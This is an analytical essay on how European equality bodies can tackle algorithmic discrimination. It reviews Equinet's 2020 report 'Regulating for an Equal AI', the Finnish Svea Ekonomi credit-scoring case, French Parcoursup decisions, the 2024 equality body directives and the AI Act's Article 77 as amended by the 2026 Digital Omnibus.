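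According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination and how to avoid it*, the scoring system calculated what percentage of each population group had a poor credit history and gave fewer points to members of groups with higher percentages. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man had no record of missed payments, and Svea Ekonomi had not looked into his income. It would have granted him the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

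When conciliation failed, the Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), the tribunal classed the refusal as direct discrimination on several grounds and ordered Svea Ekonomi to pay €100,000 if it did not change its policy within six months. The company said it would appeal but never did. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that the Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the company to change how it processed creditworthiness data and to explain the logic of the automated decision to a customer who had complained.

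This was an easier case than most will be. The applicant insisted on a reason, and the discrimination was plain once the Ombudsman knew how the system awarded points. A machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs would have required the statistical work described in the previous section. Even this case took 32 months from refusal to ruling, and the ruling bound only one lender. In a statement on Equinet's website, the Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said that other lenders appeared to use similar scoring and that her office planned to examine them.

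The French Defender of Rights took on a much larger system with weaker means. Its early work on algorithms included a 2015 publication on recruiting with digital tools and a 2017 one on the fight against benefit fraud (Défenseur des droits, 2022). In 2018 France introduced Parcoursup, a national platform through which school-leavers apply to university. Universities could sort applications with their own "local algorithms", and the government refused to disclose the criteria. The Defender issued a first decision in December 2018 on applicants with disabilities, and still cited it five years later in a list of desired reforms (Défenseur des droits, 2023).

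In January 2019, Jacques Toubon, then Défenseur des droits, issued a second decision after complaints from several people, including the senator Pierre Ouzoulias (Défenseur des droits, 2019). He made five recommendations to the minister for higher education. AEF info's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information des candidats* (2019) lists first the recommendation that information on how universities process applications be made public. The government had invoked the secrecy of the admissions juries' deliberations. Toubon answered that publication would not breach it, and a member of parliament later quoted that passage to the government in the Assemblée nationale.

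Toubon had also looked at whether universities took account of an applicant's school, a criterion that can favour pupils from prestigious schools. Pinel's parliamentary question, *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, cites the Court of Auditors' finding that 20% of the most oversubscribed non-selective courses used this criterion in 2019. AEF info's *L'Unef, le Snesup-FSU, le SAF, l'UNL et la FCPE vont de nouveau saisir le Défenseur des droits* (2020) reports that in March 2020 student and teaching unions were preparing to ask the Defender to question the government again about the local algorithms.

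The applicants' right to information came from a court ruling, after the student union UNEF challenged the rules (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020). According to Allen and Masters, the Conseil ruled that universities should specify how they had used algorithms and that rejected candidates could obtain the criteria. The Defender's decision may well have helped build the case for disclosure, but it could not force a minister to act. In Finland, by contrast, the lender faced a prohibition and the threat of a fine.

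### The 30 recommendations

Of the 30 recommendations, 17 are for equality bodies, 6 for states, and 7 for Equinet, the EU and the Council of Europe. Many come in groups of two or three, in which an equality body identifies a need and someone else is expected to meet it.

| Subject | Equality bodies | States | European level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Review their mandates (A6) | Support the review and ensure adequate powers (B3) | Work with states to secure broad enough powers (C4) |
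| Resources | Identify what they need (A7) | Provide adequate and secure resources (B4) | Work with states to secure them (C4) |
| Expertise | Designate a team (A1) and consider hiring data scientists (A2) | None | Help members understand the law (C1) and include them in expert groups (C2) |
| Where AI is in use | Hold an inquiry or desk review (A3) | Map AI systems and propose a register of public uses (B1) | Consider coordinating reviews by sector (C3) |

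The recommendations on powers are the most disappointing. In Chapter 5, Allen and Masters write that it will be "crucial" for equality bodies to be able to conduct investigations and impose sanctions, but neither power appears in the recommendations. A6 and B3 call only for "adequate and meaningful powers", and C4 for "sufficiently broad" ones. A government that does not want a stronger equality body can reply to B3 that the present powers are adequate. *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination* repeats the call for a review of mandates, but adds that some dangers of AI, such as mass surveillance, go beyond what equality bodies can oversee.

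Allen and Masters also do not discuss a problem with sanctions. A body that helps victims bring claims cannot easily judge the same claims impartially. Finland avoids this conflict by having an ombudsman investigate and a separate tribunal decide. Where one institution does both, the state would have to separate the two roles within it or leave sanctions to the courts.

The programme is also circular. An equality body is supposed to use its inquiry and gap analysis to learn which powers and resources it lacks, and then ask for them. But it needs money to hold an inquiry, and powers to get answers from unwilling companies. The practical solution is to begin with a desk review and one or two known cases, and use these to argue for more powers and resources.

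Under recommendation B4, states "must" ensure that equality bodies are adequately and securely resourced. Nearly all the other recommendations use the weaker "should". Secure funding matters because an equality body may have to investigate the government that sets its budget.

The public register in B1 is potentially the most useful of the 30, since it would address the ignorance the survey revealed. States would map the AI systems in use on their territory, publish the results and draw up detailed proposals for a legal duty of transparency, for example through a registry of public uses. The Dutch parliament was already considering a motion for one. B1 does not specify what an entry should contain. An equality body could learn that a system exists from its name and purpose, but it would also want to know the supplier, the data used and the results of any tests by sex, age or ethnic origin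 before deciding whether the system is worth investigating. A registry of public uses would not have listed Svea Ekonomi's credit scoring. For private companies, equality bodies would still depend on the wider mapping exercise, complaints and their own inquiries.

Allen and Masters give no budgets or staffing figures for their recommendations, explaining that the costs will depend on how each member responds to their report. It is reasonable not to give an exact sum, because members differ greatly in size and tasks, but Allen and Masters could have costed a few examples, such as a desk review or a two-person team. Members told them that they lacked expertise and money, but none of the survey's ten charts of results covers staff or budgets, so the survey gave them little basis for estimates.

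"Regulating for an Equal AI" does not rank its recommendations, so an equality body that can afford one new post must choose among 17 tasks itself. B4 also does not define "adequate", so the finance ministry the body applies to cannot tell whether it means one post or ten.

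## How the report was received and what EU law has since changed

EU law gives equality bodies considerably more help with AI than it did in 2020. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Allen and Masters' report, because legislators may have reached the same ideas independently. The report's influence is easiest to trace in Equinet's later work.

### Who used the report

Equinet's *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, a position paper on the draft AI Act, cites the 2020 report as one of its bases. Its author, Milla Vidina, asked for a right to an intelligible explanation of AI decisions and for a procedure by which equality bodies could trigger an investigation. She also wanted the Act's regulators to consult equality bodies in any case about discrimination.

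The Act partly meets each request. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text with the latest changes. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. People can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if it was based on a high-risk system, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring or policing. An authority that identifies a risk to fundamental rights must inform the bodies responsible for those rights and cooperate with them.

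This overlap does not prove that Equinet influenced the Act, since many organisations were lobbying for similar provisions. Article 77, the most important provision for equality bodies, does not come from the position paper. Vidina herself says the Commission's draft already contained the article's powers to obtain documents and request tests, which she thought insufficient.

Equinet also says the 2020 report laid the groundwork for its training. In 2022 it held a legal clinic on two AI cases and a course on identifying discrimination by black boxes. In 2023 members visited the French Defender of Rights to learn how to use data protection law against discriminatory AI. This was a sensible subject, since respondents to the 2019 survey had patchy knowledge of data protection law. Equinet points to a growing number of AI cases at equality bodies, on matters from insurance to a dating app, but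 does not trace any of them to the report.

Allen and Masters had advised equality bodies to take part in setting technical standards. By 2024 Equinet had liaison status with the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, that is drafting standards for the AI Act. Developers will be able to use these standards to show that they comply with the Act. Few equality bodies could spare an engineer for committee meetings, so it makes sense for the network to do this work. Equinet has also been an observer on the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence since January 2023. It commented on the committee's draft convention on AI and delivered a statement of concern at the last session in March 2024.

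Outside the network, Anna Capellà Ricart of the Autonomous University of Barcelona draws on the report in *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination*. She cites its call for a review of mandates and its point that equality bodies need guidance on applying equality law to AI. She herself argues that these bodies are the best placed to act, because they can combine information from many people and spare victims from having to detect discrimination themselves. But she warns that this takes independence and resources, which they do not always have. She treats the report as an authority and does not test whether its advice works.

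### Binding standards for equality bodies

In May 2024 the EU adopted Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, which set minimum standards for equality bodies. The directives are almost identical, but there are two because the EU treaties prescribe one legislative procedure for sex equality at work and another for most other discrimination law. The Commission's 2018 recommendation had already set out similar standards, so the directives might well have been adopted without Allen and Masters' report.

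Under the directives, an equality body must be free from outside influence and have the staff, technology and money to carry out all its tasks. It must be able to investigate suspected discrimination, with effective access to the information it needs, and to take part in court proceedings. Each state decides whether the body's findings are binding. The directives therefore provide the power to investigate, which the 30 recommendations did not include, but leave sanctions to each state.

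In *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) highlights two further rights of equality bodies. Governments must consult equality bodies on laws and policies that concern the rights in the directives, and equality bodies may ask public authorities to follow up on their recommendations. If the second right had applied in 2019, Jacques Toubon could have used it to press the French minister about Parcoursup, although the minister could still have refused to act.

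The preambles address AI directly and call for equality bodies to have the staff and technical means to assess whether automated systems comply with equality law. A preamble helps courts to interpret a directive but does not bind states. The article on resources sets no minimum budget or staffing level, so it has the same weakness as recommendation B4. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) nevertheless uses the directives to argue, in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), that a state which gives its equality body new tasks under the AI Act must also give it the resources to perform them.

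States had until 19 June 2026 to bring their law into line. In its submission that month, FRA reported new equality bodies in Italy and Spain, a merger of municipal anti-discrimination services in the Netherlands and wider mandates elsewhere, but did not say how many states had finished. It also reported that Belgium's federal government had agreed in 2025 to cut the budget of the equality body Unia by 25%. The cut would be a good test of the duty to provide resources, because a government can argue that the reduced budget is still enough.

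### Article 77 as adopted in 2024

Suppose an equality body suspects that a company's recruitment software marks women down. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* prints the 2024 wording next to the current one. Under the 2024 wording, the procedure would have been as follows:

1. **Status.** The power belonged to public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Each government had to publish a list of them by 2 November 2024. Ireland designated nine.
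2. **Documents.** The equality body could demand any documentation that the company had created or kept under the Act, in accessible language and format, if it needed this to fulfil its mandate. It had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request.
3. **Testing.** If the documents did not show whether the software broke the law, the equality body could send the authority a reasoned request for a technical test. The authority had to organise one within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body.
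4. **Confidentiality.** The equality body had to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtained.

Testing is the most valuable part, because it could produce the comparison between men and women that the equality body needs for a prima facie case. IHREC argues that documents are insufficient whenever they lack facts such as error rates for each protected characteristic. Under that interpretation, tests would be available in many cases. But the Act sets no deadline for a test. Under draft EU guidance that IHREC reviewed, a "reasonable time" would depend partly on how busy the authority was. IHREC asked for time limits and a fast track for urgent risks.

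Article 77 applies to only some of what Allen and Masters called AI, because the Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce a result. It would not cover a fixed rule written by a programmer, such as the British gym's rule about titles, though equality law applies to both kinds of system.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation intended to simplify it. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026). Article 77 was not due to apply until 2 August, so no equality body used its 2024 version.

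An equality body now sends its request for documents to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the company. The right now covers "information" as well as documentation and is no longer limited to high-risk systems. IHREC welcomed the extension to other systems, but the effect is modest because the Act requires little documentation for them. The extension may help most with software in sensitive fields that the provider has classed as not high-risk, because the provider must record its reasons and an equality body can now ask for them. Tests are still available only for high-risk systems.

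The EU says the new route is meant to clarify the procedure and strengthen cooperation. There is also a practical case for it, because an Irish company could have received requests from nine different bodies, and IHREC itself saw a risk of duplication.

IHREC still objected when the Commission proposed the change. In December 2025 it warned that market surveillance authorities would be able to delay, filter or refuse requests, and said it shared the concerns of Equinet and the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, made a similar criticism with eight other organisations in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), after negotiators had agreed the final text. They were particularly worried about oversight of AI used by police and migration authorities.

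The final text partly addresses this objection. Recital 36 confirms that equality bodies keep any power they have under other EU or national law to ask companies directly for information. The 2024 directives require effective access to information in an inquiry, so an equality body whose government has implemented them properly can go straight to the employer. One without such powers depends on the market surveillance authority to be quick and willing. The advantage of going through the authority is that it can have a company fined for giving it incomplete information, while the Act attached no such fine to requests from equality bodies.

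Equality bodies may have to send some requests to the European Commission's AI Office, which the Omnibus makes the sole supervisor of AI that very large online platforms and search engines build into their own services. An equality body that wants to know why a platform shows a job advertisement mostly to men, for example, would presumably need the Office's help. If a national authority asks the Office to take enforcement action, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

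The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems may well matter more than the new route for requests. For sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Until the rules apply, companies do not have to produce most of the documents that an equality body would want to request. It is also doubtful whether the body can demand a test before then, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system.

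Many systems will not have to meet the new requirements even after December 2027. If a company has put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. EDRi points out that this rewards companies for launching early. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their older systems into line. IHREC had asked the EU to keep the original date. The final text at least has fixed dates. The Commission had proposed that the requirements apply once it confirmed that support measures were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. For now, an equality body will usually achieve more by using its own inquiry powers and data protection law.

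One amendment, the new Article 4a, should make bias easier to detect. Developers of high-risk systems were already allowed to use data on ethnicity or health to counter bias. Article 4a extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to developers of other systems and to organisations that use AI. This will make it harder for an employer to claim that data protection law prevents it from checking its recruitment software for ethnic bias, although Article 4a does not require it to check. EDRi objects that the change will make the use of sensitive data in AI routine, including in systems that regulators hardly supervise. That is a real risk, but ethnic bias is very difficult to measure without data on ethnicity.

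### The recommendations and the law in December 2026

The table compares the main requests with the situation in December 2026. Most of the requests come from Allen and Masters, but the proposed duty on AI regulators to consult comes from Equinet's position paper.

| Subject | Request | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Adequate and meaningful powers | Inquiries and court action under the 2024 directives; access and testing under Article 77 | A requirement that findings be binding |
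| Resources | Adequate and secure resources | A duty on states to provide what the tasks require | A minimum budget or number of staff |
| Register | A map of AI systems and a register of public uses | An EU database of high-risk systems | Most other systems, and public access to some entries |
| Consultation | Places in expert groups; a duty on AI regulators to consult | Consultation on equality policy and on some AI risks | Consultation in every case about discrimination |
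| Standards | A part in setting technical standards | Equinet's liaison status | A vote |

The database falls well short of the register that Allen and Masters had in mind. Parts of it are closed to the public, and IHREC notes that equality bodies have no direct access to them either. The Commission had proposed dropping the entries for systems in sensitive fields that providers class as not high-risk. The final text keeps these entries, but according to EDRi, providers no longer have to state publicly why they consider a system exempt or in which countries it is on the market. An equality body in Croatia could therefore find a recruitment program in the database without learning whether it is sold there.

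Equality bodies also need enough independence and money to use their new rights. The Commission examined both in its annual report on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, published on 3 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026), around a fifth of the bodies reported problems such as legislation that affected their independence, or intimidation and online attacks aimed at their leaders. That figure also covers human rights institutions and ombuds institutions, so the share among equality bodies alone could be higher or lower. The Commission concluded that these bodies need reliable resources, technical expertise and legal safeguards.

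According to FRA, equality bodies often lack the money to run surveys on discrimination or raise awareness of it, and some seldom go to court even though the law allows them to. Much of this evidence comes from a 2021 FRA opinion, so it doesn't reflect any effects of the directives. But FRA's more recent research on national fundamental rights bodies in general found that governments often add tasks without adding resources, and Article 77 is one more task. FRA's surveys also show that public awareness of equality bodies is limited, even among groups at risk of discrimination. This is probably another reason, besides the invisibility of algorithms, why equality bodies receive so few complaints about AI.
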